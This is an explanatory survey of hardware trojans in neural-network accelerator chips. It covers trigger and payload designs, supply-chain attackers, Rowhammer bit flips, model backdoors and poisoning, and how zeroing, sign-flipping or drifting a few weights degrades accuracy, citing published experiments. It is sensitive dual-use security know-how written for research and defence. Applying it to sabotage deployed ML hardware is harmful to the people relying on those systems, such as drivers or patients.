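# Hardware trojans that lower a neural network's accuracy without an input trigger

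## What is a hardware trojan, and where could one sit in a chip that runs a neural network?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry before the chip reaches its user. An attacker can make the change while engineers design the circuit, while a software tool generates it, or while a factory manufactures it. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni recount in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that the term first referred to the fear that a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) might alter a circuit before making it. Researchers later extended the term to cover rogue designers, bought-in circuit blocks and design software.

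Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on neural network chips, that a trojan can leak information, drain a battery, or produce faulty outputs. In an image classifier, faulty outputs mean lower accuracy, so the network labels fewer images correctly than it would on a chip without the trojan. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that nobody can patch or remove a trojan built into the chip after fabrication. An FPGA, a chip whose logic its owner can reconfigure, is a partial exception, because loading a clean configuration removes a trojan that was in the old one.

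Researchers built most of the trojans in the literature themselves. When Polian and colleagues wrote, they knew of no fully documented case of a foundry inserting one.

### Trigger and payload

The payload is the part of a trojan that does the harm. The trigger is the condition that makes the payload act, and when the condition holds, the trojan fires. *AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with two logic gates, which are small circuits that compute one bit from other bits. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The payload is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. If one input is 0, the XOR gate passes the other input through unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate flips the other input.

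Suppose the XOR gate sits in a wire that carries a result, and its second input comes from an AND gate connected to three other wires. If any of the three carries a 0, the AND gate outputs 0 and the result is correct. When all three carry a 1, the result flips. If each wire carries a 1 in one clock cycle out of a hundred, independently of the others, the trojan fires about once in a million cycles. A factory test of a few thousand patterns would very probably miss it.

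This AND gate depends only on the values present at one moment. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) also describes sequential triggers, which include memory cells and fire on a series of values, such as 1, 0, 1 on the same wire over three cycles. A trigger can also depend on the chip's state, such as a count of inferences, and some trojans have no trigger.

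### The path of one image

An accelerator is a chip, or a configured part of one, for running neural networks. A trained network consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set by training, and the accelerator multiplies them with incoming data. Running the network once on one input is called an inference. One recent accelerator is the M100, which the Chinese carmaker Li Auto designed for automated driving. *M100* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the chip in detail.

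The network's weights and a photograph from one of the car's cameras both start in off-chip memory, DRAM chips outside the accelerator, because the accelerator's own memory is too small to hold all of a network's weights and intermediate data. The M100 has 64 gigabytes of DRAM. A memory controller between the DRAM and the accelerator turns requests for data into commands to the DRAM. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes how the controller in a graphics processor (GPU) opens the row of memory cells that contains the data, reads the columns it needs, and closes the row before opening another. The controller also refreshes the cells at regular intervals because they store bits as electric charge, which leaks away.

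Transfer circuits then copy the data into on-chip memory, and from there the weights go into one buffer and the image into another. The buffers reduce accesses to off-chip memory, which *DNN-Life* (2021) describes as the resource-intensive step.

The buffers feed an array of MAC units, the multiply-and-accumulate circuits that do most of a network's arithmetic. Each of the M100's 56 processing blocks has 8 × 64 of these units. A unit multiplies four pairs of numbers per clock cycle and adds up the products, so one array performs 2,048 multiplications per cycle. The array reaches that rate by using each value it fetches in many units at once, so a single wrong value on its way into the array can corrupt many sums.

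The sums then pass through an activation function, a simple non-linear rule. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The outputs are called activations, and a grid of them is a feature map. The M100 writes its results back to on-chip memory. If a feature map does not fit there, an accelerator sends it to DRAM, and the memory controller fetches it as the next layer's input. The cycle repeats until the last layer, which computes one raw score, a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The accelerators in *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) make this comparison in a separate step after the last layer.

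The broad plan has changed little since Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes 8 gibibytes of DRAM for weights, a matrix unit, accumulators for the sums, and an on-chip buffer for the results. Whether layers share circuits does matter for trojans. Many accelerators send every layer through the same MAC array, so one faulty MAC unit can affect every layer. The accelerators of Ahmed and colleagues give each layer its own circuits, which limits the faulty unit's effect to one layer.

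A payload could sit almost anywhere along this path. *Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) sorts published payloads into four locations: the input, the computing circuits, the intermediate data and the output. Lee and colleagues also cite payloads in the memory controller and in the clock signal that synchronizes the circuits.

### One neuron in small integers

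A neuron computes one weighted sum. Let its incoming activations be 5, 2 and 3, and its weights 4, −6 and 1. The MAC unit computes

5 × 4 + 2 × (−6) + 3 × 1 = 20 − 12 + 3 = 11.

ReLU leaves a positive number alone, so the neuron's activation is 11. Say that a second neuron in the same layer produces 4, and that the last layer turns these two activations into logits for the classes "cat" and "dog":

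cat: 2 × 11 + 1 × 4 = 26

dog: 1 × 11 + 3 × 4 = 23

The prediction is "cat". The comparison only finds the highest logit, so an error that leaves the "cat" logit highest does not change the prediction.

Weights in a trained network are usually fractions, such as 0.08. To save memory and circuit area, many accelerators store them as 8-bit integers with a shared scale. With a scale of 0.02, the integer 4 stands for 0.08. Eight bits can express 256 values, and for signed weights these normally run from −128 to 127. The top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which makes the number 4 the pattern 00000100. Sums soon outgrow this range, so a MAC unit adds up its products in a wider register and the chip scales the result back down afterwards. (The example leaves out that last step.)

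The bits of a weight are thus very unequal. Here is what happens to the prediction if one bit of the neuron's first weight flips:

| First weight | Bits | Weighted sum | Activation | Cat | Dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 00000100 | 11 | 11 | 26 | 23 | cat |
| 5 (lowest bit flipped) | 00000101 | 16 | 16 | 36 | 28 | cat |
| −124 (top bit flipped) | 10000100 | −629 | 0 | 4 | 12 | dog |

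A single weight matters much more in a network this small than in a real one, which has millions. Lee and colleagues note that small random errors in large networks generally do little harm, which is one reason coarse 8-bit numbers work. Number formats also vary. Xie and colleagues assume one-byte values when they calculate the speed of the M100's array, Ahmed and colleagues used one-bit values throughout, and GPUs often use 16-bit floating-point numbers. In a floating-point number, flipping an exponent bit does the most damage because the exponent sets the number's size.

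### Who could make the change, and what they know of the network

Knowing the network helps an attacker a great deal. Lee and colleagues cite work in which flipping 10 to 20 bits reduced a network to random guessing, but the attacker had to know the weights to choose those bits. Most people who handle a chip's design never see any weights, because the user loads them after the chip is made.

The supplier of a circuit block is in that position. Chip companies rarely design every part themselves, and they buy blocks such as memory controllers from other firms. The supplier knows how its own block works and doesn't need to know anything about the network. The buyer may know little about the block, and *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) assumes that the buyer can observe only its inputs and outputs. The same paper assumes that firms that add test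 circuitry have access to the whole chip design, so they are better placed than the supplier, though the design still doesn't contain the network's weights.

Design tools translate an engineer's description into gates and wires, and they have almost full control over the result. Polian and colleagues doubt that a large tool vendor would ship a malicious version, because discovery would ruin the vendor. They find it more realistic that an intruder would break into a chip company's computer network and swap in an altered copy. Ahmed and colleagues study FINN, an open-source compiler that generates an FPGA accelerator from a trained neural network. They assume an attacker who can modify the compiler but can't access the training data or the trained model. Because the compiler processes the model and can identify its last layer, the researchers were able to place a payload there without knowing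 the weights.

An insider at the chip company can read and edit the design directly. If the company builds the chip for its own networks, as Li Auto does, the insider might also have access to their weights.

The foundry receives a layout file that specifies every transistor and connection. Xiao and colleagues observe that a foundry has access to all layers of the design (reproduced in Tehranipoor's 2021 lecture slides, *Hardware Trojan*). The foundry could cause random failures without understanding the circuit, or reverse-engineer the circuit to cause specific ones. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the attacker could also be a single employee with access to the files, or an outsider who tampers with them on their way to the foundry. Polian and colleagues are sceptical that the foundry would be the culprit, because it gains little, there are few foundries, and a customer who found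 the change would know whom to sue.

Sometimes the hardware maker does see the network. *HAMLOCK* (2025) considers a customer who trains a model and sends it to a manufacturer to deploy on custom hardware. A dishonest manufacturer could then design the trojan around the model's weights. But an attacker who only wants to lower the network's accuracy needs that knowledge much less. A circuit can corrupt values on every inference, which can make up for not knowing which values are most important. Attackers who never see the network therefore matter more here than they would for an attack that needs one particular wrong answer.

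### Run-time faults and software backdoors

Two other kinds of attack can produce similar symptoms. The first induces faults in a trojan-free chip while it runs. Rowhammer, the best-known example, exploits a weakness of DRAM. If a program makes the memory controller open the same row again and again, charge leaks from the cells in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Lin and colleagues did this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, using only an ordinary user's program running on the same card as the victim's. They produced eight bit flips in all. A single flip, in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, cut the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by 56% to 80%. They assumed that the card's error-correcting memory was off, but a later attack has defeated that protection, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Attackers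 can also cause faults by disturbing a chip's clock or power supply, or by aiming a laser at it.

In all these cases the circuit is as its designer intended, and the attacker has to act while the chip is in use. Reloading the weights from a clean copy removes the flipped bits, but it does not help against a trojan that alters weights inside the chip, because the trojan will alter the new copy too. A flipped bit has the same effect on the network's arithmetic whatever flipped it. Fault experiments are therefore good evidence of how much damage a trojan's payload could do, but they don't show how easily someone could insert or find one.

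The second kind is a backdoor in the model. An attacker poisons the training data so that the network learns weights that work normally until an input contains a chosen pattern. The chip itself runs the model correctly. The backdoor is part of the model file, so it works on any chip that runs the model and disappears if the owner switches to a clean one, whereas a hardware trojan stays in the chip and can affect every network that runs there. An attack can also combine the two. *HAMLOCK* splits one attack between the model and the chip, so that the model looks clean by itself and misbehaves only on hardware that contains the other half.

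Xu and colleagues describe trojan attacks on neural networks, in both software and hardware, as modifications that cause wrong outputs only for deliberately designed inputs. That description fits a model backdoor well, but it leaves out circuits that make a network less accurate on the ordinary inputs it was trained for.

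## What does it mean for a trojan to need no input trigger?

A trojan that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs can't depend on a special picture to trigger it, because ordinary users may never supply one. Its payload must either act all the time or be triggered by something other than the picture. Trojans in neural network chips therefore fall into three classes: those triggered by the input picture, those triggered by something else, and those that are always active.

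An always-on trojan has no trigger. Its payload acts from the first inference onwards.

An internally triggered trojan fires based on the chip's own state, regardless of the image the network receives. The simplest trigger is a counter that goes up by one with each inference and fires at a set number. Twenty memory cells are enough to count to a million, which a network processing 30 images a second from a car camera reaches in a little over nine hours. A timer that counts clock cycles works the same way. Lee and colleagues also describe triggers that monitor memory addresses. An accelerator normally accesses its addresses in a regular pattern, so a circuit can use unusually frequent accesses to the same address as a trigger. An ordinary digital chip needs extra logic to do this. But some experimental accelerators compute inside arrays of resistive memory (RRAM), which stores numbers as electrical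 resistance. Reading a cell many times makes its resistance drift, so the drift can serve as the counter, detectable as a change in delay or voltage.

An input-triggered trojan fires only when the network receives particular data, such as one chosen image.

"No input trigger" covers trojans that are always on and those that are triggered internally. The phrase can mislead because many researchers count a counter as a trigger. *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) lists voltage, sensors and sequential logic, which includes counters, among the possible triggers. By that definition, a trojan that waits for the millionth inference has a trigger, but not an *input* trigger, because no image can activate it or prevent it from activating. The simplest example in *Hu-Fu* is a single wire connected to one of the chip's pins. That signal comes from outside the chip but doesn't depend on the image,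 so the trojan is closer to the internally triggered class than to the input-triggered one.

### The standard input-triggered design

Most of the literature followed a different design. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) assumes an attacker in the supply chain of a chip that already contains a trained network, perhaps with the weights wired permanently into the circuit to save time and power. The attacker can read every weight but has neither the training nor the test images.

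The attacker picks an image and a layer, runs the image through the clean network, and uses the pattern of values entering that layer as the trigger. The attacker then calculates how strongly each neuron in the layer raises or lowers each class's logit, changes the most useful neuron, and repeats this until the prediction changes. In the finished chip, the payload makes those changes only when the trigger pattern appears.

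Clements and Lao tried this on two seven-layer networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). In the digit network, they needed to change on average only 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two neurons, to make the network misread an image from the test set. Forcing one particular wrong digit took about 23 neurons. On the test data, both trojaned networks gave the same predictions as the clean ones in every scenario. Clements and Lao ran the experiments in software, so the results don't show how much circuitry the trojan would need.

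Lee and colleagues cite several later trojans of this type, including one in a memory controller and one that waits for a series of rare inputs. *HAMLOCK* is a recent variant in which the altered model helps signal that the chosen pattern is present, so the circuit has less to recognize.

### How the classes differ in practice

| | Always-on | Internally triggered | Input-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
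| Usual goal | Lower average accuracy | Lower average accuracy, after a delay | One chosen error |
| Attacker's part once the chip is in use | None | Usually none | Has to get the trigger in front of the network |
| Knowledge of the weights | None, if any large drop will do | None, if any large drop will do | Usually complete |
| Trigger circuit | None | Counter, timer or sensor | Circuit that recognizes the pattern |
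| Test on ordinary images | Lower accuracy from the start | Normal accuracy until the trojan fires | Normal accuracy |

The attackers' goals explain most of the other differences. Clements and Lao imagine an attacker who profits from a certain drug and makes a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients. Errors in other patients would only draw attention. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to spoil the experience of using a product by making it slightly less accurate in general, and any wrong answer serves that purpose.

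An input trigger also has to reach the camera. Li and colleagues point out that users usually supply the images, and that security would probably stop a person who walked up to a company's face recognition system in clown glasses. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) notes that an attacker who builds a trojan around one image can't be sure the user will ever show that image to the network. An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy doesn't have to do anything more once the chip has shipped.

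Clements and Lao's attacker needs the network's weights to calculate exact changes to particular neurons. A circuit that corrupts values indiscriminately doesn't require them, but the same corruption may ruin one network and hardly affect another. An attacker who hasn't seen the weights therefore can't choose the size of the accuracy drop in advance, so lowering accuracy a little takes more knowledge than lowering it a lot.

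*Hu-Fu* is an extreme case, because its attackers supply both the chip and the software that trains the network. They train some of the weights to behave badly, then train the rest until the whole network works normally. When the trojan is active, the chip adds up only the products from the badly trained weights. To cause a small loss of accuracy, the attackers would stop training those weights early.

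In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained that part to confuse aeroplanes with cars. Before the trojan fired, the network's accuracy was 91.78%, against 91.79% for a clean network, so an accuracy test at that stage would not have revealed the trojan. After it fired, the network mistook about 93% of aeroplane and car images for the other class. These two classes make up a fifth of the images, so overall accuracy must have fallen by roughly 18 points, even though there was nothing unusual in any of the images.

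Circuit sizes are harder to compare, since Clements and Lao counted neurons while later groups counted LUTs, the basic logic cells of an FPGA. An always-on trojan needs no trigger circuit, and a counter needs a few dozen memory cells. A circuit that recognizes one image by the values in a layer may have to check many of those values. The payload also affects the circuit's size. In a simple simulation, Li and colleagues found that their payload added almost no logic to an FPGA accelerator, because it could use a reset signal that the arithmetic units already had.

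### Would ordinary testing expose an always-on trojan?

The main objection to always-on trojans is that someone would notice them. Lee and colleagues call such designs rare because tests of a purchased circuit block and of the finished chip would probably reveal the effect. Li and colleagues had gone further in 2018, writing that hardware alone can make a system break down or swap two of its outputs, but can't lower accuracy slightly and stay hard to discover. They gave this as a reason for combining hardware with software, but offered no measurements to support it.

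The strength of the objection depends on the test. One kind of test runs the same input through the suspect chip and a golden reference (a trusted chip or software model) and compares the numbers exactly. An always-on payload fails this test at the first wrong number, even if every prediction is still right. In the cat-and-dog example, an exact comparison of the logits would catch even the lowest-bit flip, which left the answer unchanged.

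An accuracy test can miss a trojan's arithmetic errors because it reveals only those that change a prediction, and a small drop in accuracy can be hard to tell from chance. A buyer who has no golden reference for the chip's arithmetic may have to rely on such a test. The objection that testing would expose a trojan with no input trigger is therefore very strong where exact comparison with a reference is possible, and strong against any trojan that does heavy damage. It is weaker where a buyer can only measure accuracy and the drop is small.

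Lee and colleagues name two always-on designs that they say avoid the objection by affecting only certain images. In one of them, described in *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023), the chip replaces a few weights whenever it runs the target network, but the wrong answers appear only when the image contains a chosen patch. This trojan is not strictly always on, because it does nothing until the attacker programs it after the chip has gone into use.

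The other design exploits logic locking, which protects against foundries making and selling extra copies of a chip. The chip's designer makes some circuits depend on a secret key and withholds that key from the foundry. With a wrong key, these circuits give wrong outputs for some inputs. Many locking schemes keep that share of inputs very small, because this makes the right key harder to work out.

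*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dishonest foundry that makes extra chips, searches for a wrong key that causes errors mostly on one class of image, and sells the chips with that key installed. The foundry needs a working chip to experiment on, but it doesn't need to know the weights. The trojan is unusual because the foundry adds no circuitry of its own. The wrong key is always present, but the locked circuit makes errors only on a narrow range of values.

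Xu and colleagues simulated the attack with a single locked neuron. On ResNeXt29, the largest of their three networks, one key cut the accuracy on cars by 69.5 points and another cut the accuracy on frogs by 78.6 points. The other nine classes lost 1.7 points on average. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each class, so overall accuracy fell by about 8.5 points with the first key and 9.4 points with the second. An ordinary accuracy test would very likely detect a drop this large, and a test that reported each class separately would show which class was affected most. They concede that a trigger as broad as a whole class has limited stealth.

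They also tried to steer the errors towards a chosen wrong class, on a smaller network, but made that class only 1.15 points more likely on average. They could control when the neuron went wrong but not by how much. The attack's effect is therefore closer to lowering accuracy on one class than to producing a chosen error. It escapes the designer's tests mainly because the foundry sells the extra chips itself, so the designer never sees them.

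In both designs the damage depends on the image, so neither answers the objection as it applies to a trojan that corrupts every inference. An internally triggered trojan is harder for a tester to detect because the chip computes correctly until the trojan fires. Before then, even an exact comparison with a golden reference shows no difference in the outputs.

### Trojans that fire on unusual values

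Two designs from one research group don't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Data inside the network triggers them, but nobody chooses an input image for that purpose.

The earlier attack is the Input Interception Attack (IIA) of Odetola and colleagues. The attacker is a contractor who turns a trained network into a chip design, and who has the architecture, the weights and a small set of validation images for checking that the design works. Odetola and colleagues ran 100 such images through the design and recorded the values in one of the later layers. Most values were close to the average. The trojan fires when a value falls between three and four standard deviations from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, only about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations out. The payload then replaces the *next* image with one stored in the chip, and resets itself.

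In a run of 1,000 images, IIA fired on 20. Each firing affects one image, so IIA can lower accuracy by at most about 2 points, or less if the stored image sometimes belongs to the right class. The trojan added 381 LUTs to a digit classifier and 364 to a CIFAR-10 classifier, increases of 0.9% and 2.1%. If someone investigating a wrong answer runs the misread image again by itself, the chip will probably classify it correctly, because a different image set the trojan off.

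Odetola and colleagues suggested dividing the network's layers among several unrelated contractors as a defence, so that none of them saw the whole network. Two years later, *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) presented an attack for that situation. The contractor receives only some middle layers, along with sample inputs and outputs for checking them. These samples are enough to estimate which values are rare. In tests on digits, the extreme values estimated from as few as 100 images were within a few percent of those estimated from 1,000.

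When FeSHI fires, it sets part of a feature map to zero. The network tolerates a surprising amount of this. In the first layer of LeNet, a small digit classifier, Odetola and colleagues had to erase 29% of the values to lower accuracy by 10%, 67% to lower it by 50%, and 92% to lower it by 90%. They then built versions that watched the whole feature map, one of the six grids in it (a channel), or a single value, and ran each on five batches of 200 images. These are the results for the first layer:

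| Values watched | Firings per 200 images | Extra LUTs | Extra time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,456 | 10 to 20 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 576, in one channel | 4 to 15 | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 5.3% | 2.4% |

The version that monitors every value activates on 5% to 10% of ordinary images. In these builds the payload erased about 90% of the feature map, which makes nearly every affected prediction wrong, so average accuracy would fall by roughly 4.5 to 9 points. For any trojan that activates only some of the time, the drop in average accuracy is the share of images on which it activates times the accuracy lost on those images.

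The amount of extra logic hardly depends on how many values the trojan monitors, but the added time grows with that number, presumably because the chip checks the values one after another with the same circuit. The abstract of *FeSHI* reports up to 2% more LUTs, but the detailed results for LeNet go up to 6.8%. A tester with a clean version of the design could measure an increase of that size, or a 7% slower inference.

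Strictly speaking, IIA and FeSHI are input-triggered, because whether they fire depends on the data in the network. To a tester they look more like weak always-on trojans, because ordinary images set them off and average accuracy falls without anyone preparing a special one. Clements and Lao's trojan left predictions on ordinary test data unchanged, whereas a long enough run of ordinary images will make IIA fire. The tester may still miss the trojan, since 20 spoiled results in 1,000 are easy to mistake for the network's own errors.

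Odetola and colleagues note that a buyer can also test for the trojan more directly, by deliberately feeding the design samples with extreme values. This can expose the basic version of FeSHI, which monitors one fixed range. They also built a version that switches between five ranges, and to counter it they propose giving the contractor checking data unrelated to the images the network will process in use. This data still works for checking that the design is correct, but the contractor learns the wrong ranges from it, so the trojan may never fire.

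## How do trojans corrupt a network's weights?

A network uses the same weights for every image, so a trojan that changes a weight can affect every inference without examining any image. The payload can change the weight where the chip stores it, while the chip copies it from memory, or on the wires into the MAC unit. None of these changes alters the owner's model file.

### What a payload can do to one weight

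Zeroing sets a weight to 0, so the activation it multiplies adds nothing to the neuron's sum. Sign-flipping changes a weight w to −w, so evidence for a class becomes equally strong evidence against it.

Bit-flipping inverts a single bit of a weight. As in the cat-and-dog example, the damage depends on which bit is flipped. Flipping the top bit of the 8-bit weight 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, or −128 + 4 + 1 = −123, and flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. The size of the change depends only on the bit's position, so a top-bit flip moves any 8-bit weight by 128 steps, half of the full range.

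Gradual drift repeatedly adds a small amount to the weight, for instance after every thousand inferences. Each addition changes the weight only as much as flipping its lowest bit would, but the changes add up. Replacement swaps the weight for a value the attacker has stored in the chip.

| Payload | What 5 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −5 |
| Sign-flipping | −5 | −10 |
| Flipping the top bit | −123 | −128 |
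| Flipping the lowest bit | 4 | −1 |
| Drift, one step up at a time | 6, then 7, then 8 and so on | +1 per step |
| Replacement | Any value the attacker chose | Any |

The effect of flipping a number's top bit, which engineers often call the sign bit, depends on the number format. In a floating-point number, the flip turns w into −w. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers and the one used here, it turns 5 into −123. An experiment on sign-flipping in a floating-point network is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of flipping the top bit on an 8-bit chip.

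Tests with *MRFI* (2023), a tool that injects faults into simulated networks, confirm that the effect of an error depends on which bit it changes in both number formats. In fixed-point numbers, which behave like scaled integers, higher bits were consistently more sensitive than lower bits. In floating-point numbers, the high exponent bits were the most sensitive, followed by the sign bit, while errors in the fraction bits hardly affected accuracy.

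### Why a few weights matter so much

Training adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. If a payload changes one weight by Δw and leaves the others alone, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ gΔw + ½h(Δw)².

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight (its partial derivative), and h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes.

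Zeroing makes Δw equal to −w, and sign-flipping makes it −2w. Putting these into the formula gives

zeroing: ΔL ≈ −gw + ½hw²

sign-flipping: ΔL ≈ −2gw + 2hw².

Flipping a weight's sign instead of zeroing it doubles the first term of the loss change and quadruples the second. With w = 0.5, g = 0.02 and h = 0.4, zeroing raises the loss by −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04, and sign-flipping raises it by −0.02 + 0.20 = 0.18.

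In a well-trained network, g should be close to zero, because training would otherwise have kept changing the weight. The damage then depends on the second term, and flipping a weight's sign does about four times the damage of zeroing it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) uses this argument to explain why so few weights are dangerous. A weight matters if it is large and the curvature is high. Where the curvature is similar across a layer, the most damaging weights to change are the largest ones. Engineers have long used the same formula to find weights they can delete without harming the network.

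A weight's position in the network matters too, because every later layer processes an error made in an early one. Galil and colleagues demonstrated this on ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier whose largest weights are in its late layers. Flipping the sign of the highest-ranked weight in the whole network cost 0.13% of its accuracy. When they chose the weight from the first two layers only, a single flip cost 93.9%. (These are relative losses: a fall from 80% accuracy to 40% counts as 50%.)

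*SPINE* (2026), a study of bit flips that accumulate in quantized networks on small processors, also found that the layers nearest the input largely determine when a network fails. In the tests with *MRFI*, however, the layers differed little once each had its own number scale.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes the loss close to the original weight, and many payloads move the weight far from it. Flipping the top bit of the weight 5 turns it into −123, a change 25.6 times as large as zeroing it, which makes the second term about 655 times as large. That number is not a reliable estimate of the damage, because the curvature at 5 is a poor guide to the loss at −123. *QBitOpt* (2023), which presents a method for choosing how many bits each part of a network needs, similarly warns that the curvature captures the effect of infinitesimal changes, while rounding to a few bits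 may change a weight by much more.

The formula also treats each weight separately, but changes to several weights can cancel out. A filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across the image. A classic filter for horizontal edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle, and −1, −2, −1 at the bottom. On an evenly lit patch where every pixel is 1, the output is 0, as it should be with no edge. If a payload flips the sign of the 2, the output becomes −4. If it flips the −2 as well, the output returns to 0. The filter still handles real edges badly, but much of a photograph is fairly even. Galil and colleagues observed such cancellation in several networks and therefore allowed only one flip per filter.

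Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, found that bit flips can conflict, so that adding more does less damage. In a small digit classifier with about 50,000 weights, they flipped one bit in each weight separately, recorded the loss, and then flipped the most damaging bits together. The relative loss of accuracy was 88% with one flip and 97% with 35, but only 89% with 140. Guessing among ten digits would give a loss of about 90%, so the network did worse than guessing with 35 flips and about as well as guessing with 140.

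Even an exact prediction of the loss would not determine the accuracy. A common loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes, if a payload lowers p from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.50 and the answer is still right. If p falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the answer is now wrong. Accuracy depends on how many images are close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, which neither g nor h measures. The loss can also keep growing after accuracy has fallen to the level of random guessing.

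### Slow drift on an FPGA

The formula should work best for small steps. If a trojan moves a weight by the same amount δ each time, in the direction that raises the loss, after k steps the loss has risen by about k|g|δ + ½hk²δ². The first term grows in proportion to k. The second starts out tiny but grows with k², so it is a hundred times as large after ten steps as after one. Damage from drift should therefore begin slowly and speed up.

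Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built trojans of this kind in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, a paper for the 2026 International Symposium on Quality Electronic Design. They ranked the weights of the small classifier LeNet-5 by partial derivative, the g in the formula. This is a sensible choice for drift, because when Δw is small, its square is even smaller, so the curvature hardly matters at first. It is less suitable for one large change to a well-trained network, where g is near zero and the curvature determines the effect.

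They then designed six trojans that gradually alter the weights, and ran them on a Zybo Z7-20, an inexpensive FPGA board. Final accuracy fell as low as 15.2%, not much better than guessing among ten classes, and the largest drop was 83.6 percentage points. If both figures are for the same trojan, the clean network's accuracy was 98.8%. Each trojan added at most 136 LUTs, about 0.30%, and less than 0.025 watts of power. The Input Interception Attack of Odetola and colleagues, which has to monitor values inside the network, needed almost three times as many LUTs.

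The result is stronger evidence than a software simulation because the trojans ran on a physical chip, but it covers only one small network. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, few enough to keep on the chip, where a drifting value can stay in place between inferences. An accelerator that fetches a large network's weights from off-chip memory for each inference would overwrite the drifted value with a clean one. A trojan there would have to store the amount of drift and reapply it each time.

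IEEE, the engineers' association, says in a summary of the paper that such a trojan is hard to notice because it is either inactive or causes only a tiny drift in accuracy, and that standard verification is unlikely to find it. That is plausible for a test when the chip is new, since the harm comes later. Repeating an exact comparison with a golden reference during the chip's life would be much more likely to find the trojan.

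### Searching for sensitive weights by trial

Weights can also be ranked without derivatives. In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint from June, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) changed groups of weights in a software copy of a network and measured the accuracy after each change. They kept the groups that lowered accuracy by more than 0.5 points, split them in half, and repeated the test until they reached single weights. They describe the method as gradient-based, but the published algorithm computes no gradients. It makes each change and counts the errors, so it doesn't depend on the formula or on the link between loss and accuracy.

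The experiments used two types of network on four datasets. The first type was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every neuron in a layer to every neuron in the next. The second was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters across its input. One dataset, Fashion-MNIST, contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The heart disease and cancer datasets have two classes each, and the date fruit dataset has seven.

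| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Weights zeroed | Accuracy after | Weights sign-flipped | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, date fruit | 91.1% | 7 | 65% | 3 | 54% |
| MLP, heart disease | 89% | 4 | 56% | 2 | 47% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 12 | 83% | 12 | 57% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 6 | 56% | 2 | 12.8% |
| CNN, cancer in tissue images | 91.9% | 5 | 59.8% | 6 | 42.3% |

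On average, zeroing lowered accuracy by 26.7 percentage points and sign-flipping lowered it by 48.1. Each drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, and the figures in the table reproduce both averages. However, the averages combine tasks on which random guessing would achieve different accuracies. Guessing gets about half of a two-class task right if the classes are balanced, so a 42-point drop on heart disease already makes the network useless.

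Sign-flipping did more harm than zeroing in every row, as the formula predicts. Only the row for the MLP on Fashion-MNIST has the same number of weights for both payloads. In that row, the accuracy drop was 5.7 points with zeroing and 31.7 with sign-flipping, more than five times as large. The formula's factor of about four applies to the loss from changing one particular weight in a well-trained network, whereas Frman and colleagues changed twelve weights together and ran a separate search for each payload.

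In their preprint, Frman and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights but has no access to the training or test data, yet their search needs labelled data to measure accuracy. They also used the same 20% of each dataset to choose the weights and to score the result. This inflates the drops in accuracy, because the search picks whichever weights happen to do most harm on those examples. The heart disease test has only 61 patients, so each patient changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

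It is also unclear whether they changed neurons or individual weights. The results tables list the numbers as "neurons attacked", while the text and a later table list the same numbers as weights. The difference is large, since a first-layer neuron in an MLP for Fashion-MNIST has 784 weights, one for each pixel.

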